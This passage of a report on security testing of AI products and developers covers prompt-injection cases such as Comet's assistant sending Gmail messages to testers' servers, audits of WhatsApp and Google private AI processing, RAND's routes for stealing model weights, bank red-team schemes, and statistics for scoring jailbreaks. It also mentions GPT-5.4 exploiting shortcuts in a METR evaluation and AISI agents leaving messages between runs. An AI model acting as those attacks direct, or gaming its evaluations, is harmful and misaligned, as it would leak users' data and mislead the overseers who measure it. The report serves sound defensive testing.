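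Testers who examine one part of a product usually have to make assumptions about the other parts. Suppose the letting-agent company's software has a page for changing the bank account into which tenants pay their deposits. Web testers confirm that only a logged-in customer can open it. Another team tests the model alone and confirms that it cannot log in to anything. Both results are correct, but the company then lets the assistant use the customer's login so that it can look up rents. A stranger can now reach the bank account page through an email that the assistant reads.

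The web testers had assumed that a logged-in customer was a person who knew what they were doing, and the model testers had assumed that the model could only write text. Neither team made a mistake, so repeating their tests more carefully would not help. Someone has to test the attack route between the web application and the model. A host should also repeat this kind of test whenever it gives an agent a new tool or permission, even if the model hasn't changed.

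An attack can also start in a product's ordinary software. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes a weakness that the security company Zenity Labs found in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which companies use to automate office work. An employee who clicked one malicious link could unknowingly have launched an agent that the attacker controlled from outside. The flaw was a familiar type of web vulnerability, in which a link triggers an action in a logged-in person's account. According to SecurityWeek, Zenity reported it on 4 June 2026 and OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June. A team that only fed the model malicious text would have missed this flaw, because the attacker did not need to trick the model into anything and the agent would have followed the instructions it started with.

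### Four audits that clients later published

Security firms normally deliver their reports only to the client, but some clients later allow publication. Besides the Comet test, three reviews from 2025 give unusually full figures, all for services that use AI to process private data on a company's servers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports on Trail of Bits' work for Meta. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes NCC Group's review of the same service, and the pages of the public report are still marked "Client Confidential". *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) covers NCC Group's review of a similar service from Google.

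| Audit | Effort | Left out | Findings | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, by Trail of Bits | April 2025; team size and duration unpublished | Unpublished | Four techniques, used in five successful attacks; no severities published | Perplexity says it closed the gaps before launch |
| WhatsApp, by Hess and colleagues | Six consultants, 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025 | Partners' services, physical attacks | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved |
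| WhatsApp, by Bakos Lang and colleagues | 115 person-days in the first half of 2025 | Partners' services, outside code | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |
| Google, by Anderson and colleagues | Ten consultants, 100 person-days from April to September 2025 | Phone apps, part of the chip platform | 11: 3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational | None listed as fixed; Google says it is working on them |

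The last three are not pure penetration tests. The consultants had source code or internal documents, and spent much of their time reading.

In all five attacks in the Comet test, the user asked only for a summary of a web page, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the testers' server. Perplexity's head of security credits the testers with helping the company close these gaps before launch. Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* reports that Comet came out in July 2025. On 20 August, Brave, which makes a rival browser, disclosed that Comet's assistant could still take instructions from the text of a web page when a user asked for a summary.

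Chaikin and Sahib, the Brave researchers behind *Agentic Browser Security*, were developing their own assistant and had an interest in making Comet look bad. But other organisations also reported serious vulnerabilities in Comet between August and October, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Nothing published shows whether Brave bypassed the fixes or found a route they had never covered. Either way, a buyer who heard in July that a respected firm had audited Comet for prompt injection would have been too confident.

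The WhatsApp audits also considered attackers inside Meta, which owns WhatsApp. WhatsApp normally encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them. A model cannot summarise encrypted messages, so Meta decrypts them inside sealed areas of its processors, which should keep out even its own engineers. Before sending anything, the user's phone checks a digital fingerprint of the software in the sealed area. Hess and colleagues found that the system loaded some settings after taking this fingerprint, so a malicious employee could have used them to add code without changing the fingerprint. They also found that an attacker who broke in once could have kept reusing the system's proof of identity to impersonate it.

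Neither flaw was in the model, and Meta repaired both before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that developers could have caught many of the problems with negative testing, which means deliberately making components misbehave to see how the rest of the system responds.

That article also opens by saying that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the full report lists two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved. The article later mentions that Meta partly addressed four issues, but not that two of them were high-severity. Anyone relying on an audit should read the table of repairs as well as the introduction.

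Trail of Bits (Hess and colleagues) and NCC Group (Bakos Lang and colleagues) examined the same service, so their ratings can be compared. Both found that WhatsApp did not check the processor's claimed security updates against a certificate signed by its manufacturer. Trail of Bits rated this high, and NCC Group rated it low. They seem to have disagreed in the other direction about non-expiring approvals for old software, which Trail of Bits rated informational and NCC Group rated medium. NCC Group's ratings take account of how hard a flaw is to exploit, which may explain some of this. Comparing one firm's count of high-severity findings with another's is therefore unreliable.

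heise online's *Writing Help* gives a total of 49 vulnerabilities for the two reports. This total is misleading because it counts the update check twice and includes 16 informational findings, some of which are closer to advice than to vulnerabilities.

NCC Group was much less worried about prompt injection in WhatsApp than Trail of Bits was in Comet, and both firms were probably right. WhatsApp's summarising model can only write summaries, with no access to other accounts and no tools for sending anything, so Bakos Lang and colleagues expected the worst result to be a wrong summary. They recorded one exception, rated low and since fixed, in which someone who joined a group chat late might have been able to access earlier messages through another member's summary. Comet's assistant could open the user's mailbox and visit an attacker's website, and these permissions made much the same model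 weakness far more serious.

The Google review shows how far outside testers may have to trust the host. NCC Group wanted to confirm that a crash would not write users' private data into a file for engineers to read. Its consultants lacked permission to inspect the system directly, so Google shared its screen, deliberately crashed three programs and showed that no such file appeared. This is decent evidence about those three programs, but Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not feasibly check whether private data reached any other programs, and that they had to trust Google's internal tools.

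### Where product tests go wrong

Some hosts have the testers attack a demonstration instead of the product that customers use. The demonstration may have a tidy inbox, one connected account and an older model, while a customer's mailbox can have thousands of messages and a forgotten calendar connection. Bakos Lang and colleagues worked mostly from source code and in development environments, and warn that the code may have changed by the public launch. CAISI avoided this problem by attacking the released version of ChatGPT Agent.

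Since the letting-agent company's testers work on a separate copy of the assistant, an engineer should compare the copy with the live product at the start and end of the test, including the model version, standing instructions, tools, permissions and filters. The testers can then repeat their most important attacks on the live product, using only test accounts and planted documents. If an attack works on the copy but not on the live product, the engineer needs to find the difference that explains this before anyone assumes the live product is safe from that attack.

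Leaving connected services out of scope is harder to avoid. Both WhatsApp audits excluded the systems of Cloudflare, which publishes records of approved software, and Fastly, which helps to hide users' identities from Meta. Meta has no right to authorise an attack on either company. But Bakos Lang and colleagues considered attacks on specific users infeasible only if Meta did not collude with such partners, and testing at Meta cannot establish that.

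A host can still test its own side of the connection. The letting-agent company could replace the outside web search with an imitation that returns malicious pages, broken data or nothing, and see how the assistant responds. It could also ask the search provider for a recent report on the provider's own testing. The penetration test report should list any service that remains untested beside its main conclusion, where the product director will see it, rather than in an appendix.

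Testers of AI products also tend to report strange outputs as security flaws. If an email made the letting agents' assistant write all its replies in rhyming couplets, that would be embarrassing, but nobody would lose money or data. To count as a security finding, an attack should give a particular attacker something they were not supposed to have, such as a document, a payment or control of an account. If a report lists 40 strange replies and one leaked passport scan, readers can easily overlook the scan.

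The couplets are still worth recording in the testers' notes, because they show that a stranger's email can change what the assistant writes to tenants. An attacker might use the same route to send tenants a false account number. The two flaws CAISI found also looked useless at first. The letting-agent company's testers could keep a separate list of such leads and return to it in the fifth week, when they are due to combine weaknesses under the brief.

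## Testing the computers, staff and suppliers that protect a model

A test of an AI product starts from what a customer or a stranger can reach. Someone who wanted to steal the model itself would attack the developer's computers, employees and suppliers, and testing those defences is more like testing a bank's security than testing a chatbot.

An intruder's main target is the model weights, but they might also copy the training data or alter it so that the next model misbehaves. Internal research systems hold code, experimental results and unreleased models. Some employees can log in to all of these, and suppliers such as cloud companies run many of the computers.

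In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations. Some require little money, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a developer with excellent encryption can still lose its weights if an engineer has left a second copy on a badly protected server.

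Research know-how is even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. Penetration testers can check who has access to the documents, but they can't determine what an engineer might tell a new employer.

### Why nobody can undo the theft of weights

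A company cannot disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. Nobody can recall the copy or monitor its use, which is also true of weights that a developer has published. The thief also avoids most of the cost, which comes from training the model. According to RAND, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief would still need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

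The developer may not learn of the theft, since most state-backed intruders go unnoticed for years. Newer models will eventually overtake the stolen one, but it will keep the capabilities it had when it was stolen.

The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. At one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte would take more than 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work. A test team can check whether the limit works at a particular data centre by sending out a large file of random numbers, timing the transfer, and then looking for a route that the limit doesn't cover.

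### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including staff of leading AI companies, and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Testing that RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everyone at random | Internal reviews |
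| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Compulsory outside reviews and a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Continuous penetration testing, attempts to enter buildings, and a well-funded, elite outside team that sees the design and code |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Repeated attempts to extract weights, by testers with experience of intelligence agencies |
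| SL5 | The few operations that those states care about most | An active search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. A developer's claim to meet SL2 therefore does not include protection against threats from its own staff.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its experts mostly agreed about the lower two levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are also becoming outdated, because AI agents have got much better at breaking into computers since 2024. SL3 may now be needed to stop an attacker whom SL2 would have stopped then.

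### Checking a developer's claim

RAND describes its lists of measures as a guide, not a complete standard. An auditor can confirm that a developer has every measure on the SL3 list, but testers have to attack the developer's systems to find out whether those measures stop an attacker.

1. The testers look for every copy of the weights, including those in research, in internal products and at customers' sites. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2.
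2. They count the people who can copy the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a few dozen at most.
3. The developer creates a decoy the size of the real weights, fills it with random numbers, and stores and guards it in the same way. The testers try to steal the decoy, so that a successful test does not put a real copy into the world.
4. One tester starts with an ordinary engineer's account and laptop, and another with those of a senior administrator.
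5. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security. The developer gives the testers a way past one layer, and they attack the other.
6. The testers try to get into the building, and to talk the helpdesk into resetting a password.
7. Afterwards, the developer compares the testers' log with its own alarms.

If the decoy gets out, the claim is false. If it stays in, the alarms may still show that the developer was lucky.

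Higher levels are harder to test because no private team has a state's resources. The FBI's director has implied that China alone employs more than 175,000 hackers, and leading states keep stocks of software flaws unknown to the makers. The developer can partly make up for this by giving the testers what a state might already have. For instance, it can assume a secret flaw in its login software, give the testers an administrator's session and see whether the remaining defences stop them. This tests the consequences of a break-in but doesn't show how likely one is.

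The same method works for bribery and blackmail. Testers cannot try these on real employees, but they can start with the access a bribed employee would have.

### How the financial sector tests in secret

Financial regulators have the most developed rules for testing an organisation by attacking it without warning its defenders. Britain's scheme, CBEST, has existed since 2014, and the European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar framework, TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for the most important financial firms. It has applied since January 2025 (ECB, 2025). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which closely follow TIBER-EU. The British figures below come from the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*.

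| | CBEST | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 6 weeks | Up to 6 months to submit the scope |
| Research on likely attackers | About 10 weeks | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| Closure | About 4 weeks | Joint replay within 10 weeks of the attack, then a summary and a repair plan |
| Outside testers | An accredited firm whose certified staff have passed exams in simulated attacks | A manager with 5 years' experience and two testers with 2 years each; five earlier assignments between them; five references; insurance |
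| Outside researchers | An accredited firm with a certified manager | A manager with 5 years' experience and a colleague with 2; three earlier assignments between them; three references |

A CBEST test takes 9 to 12 months on average. An EU test would take more than a year if the firm used all the time allowed for preparation and closure. Because the tests are expensive, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) treats one test every three years as normal.

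Inside the firm, only a small control team knows about the test, which it runs under a code name. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends that the team include senior people at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, and usually only one expert for each system under attack. If the defenders detect the testers, the report reaches these senior people, who can keep it from growing into a real emergency.

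The firm's security staff learn about the test only after the attack is over. If they notice something earlier, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing the test. The European Commission's rules require the regulator to approve the proposal.

A separate team, always from outside the firm, studies who might attack the firm and what those attackers could find out about it. The firm then chooses at least three attack scenarios with different attackers. Under the EU rules, only one scenario may be based on an imagined future threat instead of evidence. CBEST requires every firm to at least consider attacks by an insider and attacks through a supplier.

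The testers attack the live systems that customers depend on, try to reach agreed targets and report at least once a week. They are not allowed to deliberately interrupt important services. Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as a password or access to an internal network. Real criminals could spend months on the same obstacle, so a test without leg-ups might reveal a lot about the outer defences but nothing about the systems behind them.

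Attackers and defenders write separate reports, then replay the attack together, step by step, in a joint review. They also try ideas that the testers had no time for. According to the ECB, its 2025 update made this exercise compulsory. It may be the most useful part of the test, because the defenders find out what was happening while their screens looked normal.

In the EU, the regulator assigns a test manager and a deputy, approves the scope and the attack plan, and can reject the testers. The Commission strongly encourages regulators not to let these managers supervise the same firm during the test, so that the firm has less reason to hide its weaknesses. For the same reason, a firm tested under TIBER-EU receives a certificate that it carried out the test properly, rather than a pass or fail.

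Under CBEST, the Bank of England also requires testers to report a firm that they suspect of manipulating the test by leaving weak systems out of the scope, warning the defenders, altering the reports or pressing testers for a good result. A firm must likewise report testers who manipulate the results. The testers' duty to report at least gives those who fear losing a client an acceptable reason to refuse to go along with manipulation.

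### What the bank tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests in which the attackers used 469 tactics successfully, an average of 36 per test. The Bank does not report how many tactics failed, or how many firms had each weakness.

Many of the weaknesses were ordinary. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Poorly adjusted monitoring missed the early stages of attacks, and some firms had not separated their test systems from the ones customers use. The most common scenarios involved suppliers, deceived employees and malicious insiders.

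These firms have large security budgets, and regulators have been running such tests for more than a decade. AI companies are younger and have grown very quickly, so a first test of one would probably find similar problems. The test budget should cover simple attacks, such as trying to trick helpdesk staff over the phone, as well as exotic attacks on the chips.

### What AI developers could copy

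Most of the procedure would work at an AI company with few changes. The ECB says organisations of any size in any sector can use TIBER-EU. Like a bank, an AI company could set up a small control team, keep its defenders uninformed, give the testers leg-ups and hold a joint replay.

The EU rules also allow several firms that share a supplier to test it together, with at least one scenario aimed at the supplier's own systems. This would suit AI developers, many of which rent computers from the same few cloud companies. The cloud companies would probably also prefer one thorough joint test to several separate ones.

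Other parts do not transfer as well:

- **Evidence about attackers.** Criminals have been robbing banks for a long time, and investigators have documented their methods. RAND could name only one clear public leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. An AI developer may therefore need more imagined scenarios than the EU rules allow a bank.
- **The interval.** Three years is too long for a company that trains several new models a year. Data centres change more slowly than models, but a developer should at least repeat the test when it moves its weights to a new one.
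- **The testers.** Five years' experience of attacking banks does not teach anyone how researchers use weights. The EU rules expect testers to know the firm's business, and few people can meet the equivalent requirement for AI.
- **Physical attacks.** CBEST may leave these out, while RAND expects them from SL3 upwards.
- **The insiders.** At an AI company, they include AI agents with access to internal systems. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a developer should test what one of its own agents could steal.

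The biggest difference is that financial authorities can order a test, reject the testers and demand a repair plan, while the government institutes that test AI models mostly depend on the developers' cooperation. A developer can ask its board or an outside auditor to approve the scope and receive the full report. This is better than letting the head of security do both, but neither the board nor the auditor can force the developer to be tested.

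A small host can use the method too. The letting-agent company has no weights to protect, but its support staff can reset customers' passwords. The two managers named in the rules of engagement could have a tester phone support, pretend to be a letting agent locked out of a test account, and ask for a password reset. The company should not punish staff who are fooled, or they will hide the next mistake. If the trick works, the company can have support call customers back on the number on file before resetting a password, then repeat the test a month later with a different caller.

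### What developers must do and what they disclose

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to state which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders not backed by a state, which roughly matches SL3. Each developer decides which other attackers to expect. Signatories must also check that their defences work, and the code lists red teaming and independent reviews among the ways to do so. Unlike the financial rules, it does not set a minimum length for the test attack, specify the testers' experience or require the developer to keep the test secret from its defenders.

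Developers have published far less about attacks on their own networks than about attacks on their models. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that the security firm SpecterOps was carrying out simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, but gave no findings. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the computers holding its weights, but this describes the defence without showing how it performed in a test. No leading developer seems to have published a full outside report on an attempt to steal its weights, so the public cannot tell which of RAND's levels any of them has reached.

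Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly available products, which reveal little about who can copy a model's weights. They want auditors to examine information security, including the risk of theft, with access to staff and confidential records.

The Bank of England publishes the combined results of many firms without naming any of them, to avoid giving attackers useful details. That would be harder with half a dozen leading AI developers, because readers might guess which one had a particular weakness. An authority could still publish the common weaknesses every two years or so, after the developers had fixed them.

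## Scoring results and deciding when to stop

By the end of the fifth week, the letting-agent company's testers might have three attacks that worked and several hundred attempts that failed. The product director needs to know how serious the successes are and how much the failures prove. Both questions involve some arithmetic, which is less reliable for the failures.

### Rating a single finding

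A useful rating covers what the attacker gains, how much skill the attack takes, how often it works, how likely somebody is to notice, and what special access the attacker needs. The table shows ratings for three invented findings.

| Finding | Consequence | Skill needed | Repeatability | Chance of detection | Special access | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email gets the assistant to send out a passport scan | Identity theft, one tenant at a time | Some practice at fooling AI | 50 of 100 tries | Low, since few people read their sent messages | None | High |
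| A web page gets the assistant to send a false account number | A tenant loses a deposit | A specialist | 3 of 100 tries | Moderate, since a tenant may phone to check | A way past the web filter | Medium |
| One customer can read another's email | Many people's data leaks at once | An ordinary programmer | Every time | Low, since it looks like normal use | A paid account | Critical |

The chance of detection matters much more for an unreliable attack than for a reliable one. Suppose a letting agent notices one failed attempt in five and then permanently blocks the sender. An attack that works half the time has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%, chance of succeeding before the block. For an attack that works 1% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 5%. Better detection would nearly stop the unreliable attack but do little against the reliable one, so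 the flaw that the reliable attack exploits needs to be fixed.

### Why software severity scores fit badly

Most security teams rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on the damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and on characteristics of the attack, such as whether it works over a network and whether the attacker needs a login.

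CVSS has no field for how often an attack works. The nearest is "attack complexity", which in version 3.1 can only be low or high. A tester who considers a 50% success rate reliable enough would choose low for the passport attack and get a score of 7.5 (high severity), while a colleague who disagrees would choose high and get 5.9 (medium). An attack that works once in 200 tries would also get 5.9. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that organisations interpret the criteria differently even for ordinary flaws.

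*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) describes a related problem. Version 3.1 cannot directly represent some behaviour peculiar to AI services, such as an agent stuck in an expensive loop or an attacker who floods a model with prompts to run up the owner's bill. Scorers have to approximate these with the existing fields, so quite different attacks get similar scores. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison could score zero, because it need not damage the chatbot's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

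CVSS also ranks the company's findings in the wrong order. The flaw that exposes other customers' email scores 6.5, below the passport attack's 7.5, because the attacker needs an account and CVSS doesn't measure how many people lose their data. The company can still give the CVSS score to customers whose security staff ask for one, but should not use it to decide what to fix first.

### Scales made for jailbreaks

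Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking starts with what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools. If it adds nothing, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest of five levels. Otherwise, the score also depends on how many kinds of task the jailbreak works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The total gives a minimum level, which judges may raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

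The same behaviour can get a different rating on this scale a few years later, so each rating needs a date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have been serious, but every scanner detects it today, so the same jailbreak would rate zero.

A jailbreak found in a confidential test scores zero for how easily an attacker could find it as long as the trusted tester keeps it secret, but a leak would immediately raise that score. It would be safer to record two ratings, one for now and one for after a leak.

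Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others after the dispute over Fable 5. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The system grades a jailbreak's capability gain, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, much like Anthropic's draft. The security group 0din has its own numerical score, the *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework*.

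A shared scale will not help much if only the host applies it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* criticizes developers for using opaque criteria to grade reported jailbreaks and calls on them to publish those criteria. In a commissioned test, the host and the testers can rate every finding independently and record where they disagree.

### What a success rate means

The exploit chain against ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time. At a 50% success rate, an attacker who can make three independent attempts has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once, since the chance that all three fail is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

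Even a low success rate per attempt adds up over many attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker who made 50 would have a 51% chance of at least one success against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon.

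An average success rate doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by repeating a request. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed against each of two chatbots. With the first, every forbidden request has a 20% chance of working on each try, so an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting any particular answer. With the second, a fifth of the requests always work and the rest never do, so repeating a request doesn't help. Testers should report the success rate for each request as well as the average.

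OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where testers can measure it. An attack that works 2% of the time needs 50 tries on average. If each try costs €1, a success costs €50 on average, which the payment fraudster in the company's brief can easily afford with a budget of €5,000.

How many times to repeat an attack depends on how precise the estimate has to be. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of how often a prompt causes a failure stabilize after about 20 to 50 tries. That is enough to distinguish an attack that works 50% of the time from one that works 10% of the time. With 100 tries, the company can be fairly confident that the passport attack's true rate is between 40% and 60%, and that the rate for the false account number is between about 1% and 8%.

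### What no success means

An attack that fails in all 300 tries could still have a true success rate above zero. If it worked 1% of the time, it would fail 300 times in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and any higher rate would make that less likely. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tries approximates this bound (here, 3/300 = 1%). The bound holds only if the tries are independent and representative of what a real attacker would do.

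The same rule works for time if breaks occur at a constant rate. If testers find no break in 2,000 hours, about a working year for one person, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/2,000, or one break per 667 hours.

The letting-agent company is buying much less than that. Four people attacking full-time for four weeks put in about 640 hours. Even if they spent all of it on one goal and never reached it, the upper bound would be one break per 213 hours. At that rate, an identity thief with three eight-hour days would succeed about 11% of the time, and a fraudster working full-time for a month, or about 160 hours, would succeed about 53% of the time. A spotless result would thus say something useful about the thief but very little about the fraudster. (The testers are probably more skilled than either, which makes the real chances lower.)

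### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two teams that work separately can estimate how many flaws they both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the flaws, there are 30 in total (12 × 10 / 4). The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

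Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. Eick and colleagues brought it to software inspection by treating the defects each inspector found as a separate catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), they applied it to 13 review sessions but could not check the estimates because they did not know the true number of defects. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to the actions of AI agents. A common correction for small samples adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 13 × 11 / 5 − 1, or about 28 flaws instead of 30.

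The estimate is too low when some flaws are easy for both teams. Suppose the four shared flaws were obvious enough for any team to find. Without them, one team found eight hard flaws and the other found six, with none in common. If there were 100 hard flaws, two teams finding eight and six at random would share none about 60% of the time. The lists that produced an estimate of 30 flaws are therefore also quite compatible with a total of 104.

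This is a realistic worry, since the ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study overlapped mainly on the same two vulnerabilities.

The estimate can also be too high if the teams tend to look for flaws in different places. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes two automated searches for citations, one by label and one by name. Authors need only one of the two, so each search mostly found citations the other could not, and the small overlap inflated the estimate. A host using capture-recapture should give both teams the same brief, keep them from talking to each other, and treat the estimate as a rough guide. If the teams' findings overlap very little, many flaws probably remain, but a large overlap may only mean that both teams found the easy ones.

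### Why attackers who adapt break the arithmetic

Attackers choose their attempts deliberately. In the FAR.AI report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by comparing two sets of jailbreaks built from the same 67 techniques. Software combined techniques at random to make 1,000 jailbreaks, and one experienced tester chose the combinations for another 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the forbidden requests in one field, such as chemistry or hacking.

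| Model | Random combinations that were universal | Expert's combinations that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

The expert raised the success rate for Gemini about 25-fold without tailoring the jailbreaks to any of the models. A success rate therefore depends as much on how testers choose their attempts as on the model.

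Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations of techniques puts the upper bound on their rate at 0.3% (three divided by 1,000). The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a rate of 0.3% would leave more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues sensibly report the zeros as a minimum cost of finding a jailbreak, not as proof of security. Their tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, like those AISI's experts used to break GPT-5.6's safeguards.

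Attempts are not independent either. Suppose the company's 300 failed emails consist of 30 ideas with ten wordings each, and the wordings of an idea tend to fail together. The testers have then effectively made about 30 attempts, so the upper bound is closer to 10% than to 1%.

Testers also learn, so their success rate isn't constant. They may fail for 400 hours while they work out how the assistant treats different kinds of text, then break it three times in one afternoon. Assuming a constant rate in such a case makes the assistant look safer than it is, because a team that stopped after 400 hours would have reported a reassuring result just before its first success.

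One discovery can change every later success rate. Suppose 300 tries fail, then a tester finds a better approach and ten of the next 20 tries work. The report should give a success rate of 50%, because the attacker will use the new approach from then on. The overall rate of 10 in 320, or about 3%, combines tries from before and after the discovery and doesn't describe either period.

The formulas work best for one fixed attack that the testers repeat in fresh conversations. They also suit automated attackers that start each run from scratch, as long as one run cannot leave messages for the next. AISI's agents left such messages in July. When people search for attacks, the upper bound is best read as optimistic, and the hours they spent and the methods they used matter more than the bound itself.

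### Deciding whether an attack worked

Planting a passport scan at the letting-agent company prevents most arguments about whether an attack succeeded. In a test for harmful answers, though, a person or a model has to judge each answer, and both make mistakes.

Timm and colleagues used AI models to judge answers, then had people label 600 of them. The automated judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real ones. If only ten of 1,000 answers were real successes, such a judge would find about eight of them and wrongly report about 23 others, so roughly three-quarters of the reported successes would be wrong. If the judge reported no successes in 300 tries, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 1.3% instead of 1%, because the judge misses nearly a quarter of real successes. A host should have people check every reported success and a random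 sample of the reported failures.

A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which the true attack success rate is 50% for both models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. But the measured rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the judge raises more false alarms about the first and misses more successful attacks on the second. Testers therefore need to measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

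Sometimes the test questions are at fault. The same paper found that some requests in a set of 160 supposedly harmful ones were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such a request is counted as broken even though there is nothing wrong with answering it.

Cheating by the model also distorts scores. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When reviewers excluded cases where the model had exploited a shortcut, the estimate fell to about six hours, according to OpenAI. This was a capability evaluation, but results from automated attackers need the same review.

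### Comparing models tested with unequal effort

Published success rates often differ because one attacker had more tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* discusses a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study's method could use 392 answers to each request, while the rival had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison shows little about which method is better.

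The paper's experiments suggest that repetition alone accounts for much of the measured success of jailbreaks. Asking Llama 2, an older model, each plain question 50 times with the randomness turned up produced at least one forbidden answer for 83% of the questions. In another study, which used a somewhat different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model.

OpenAI recommends using the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model to make comparisons fair. Timm and colleagues came close by running the same 1,500 jailbreaks on each model. They estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so the ranking is more informative than the dollar amounts. Even with identical attacks, the comparison can be unfair if one developer has already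 trained its model against similar ones.

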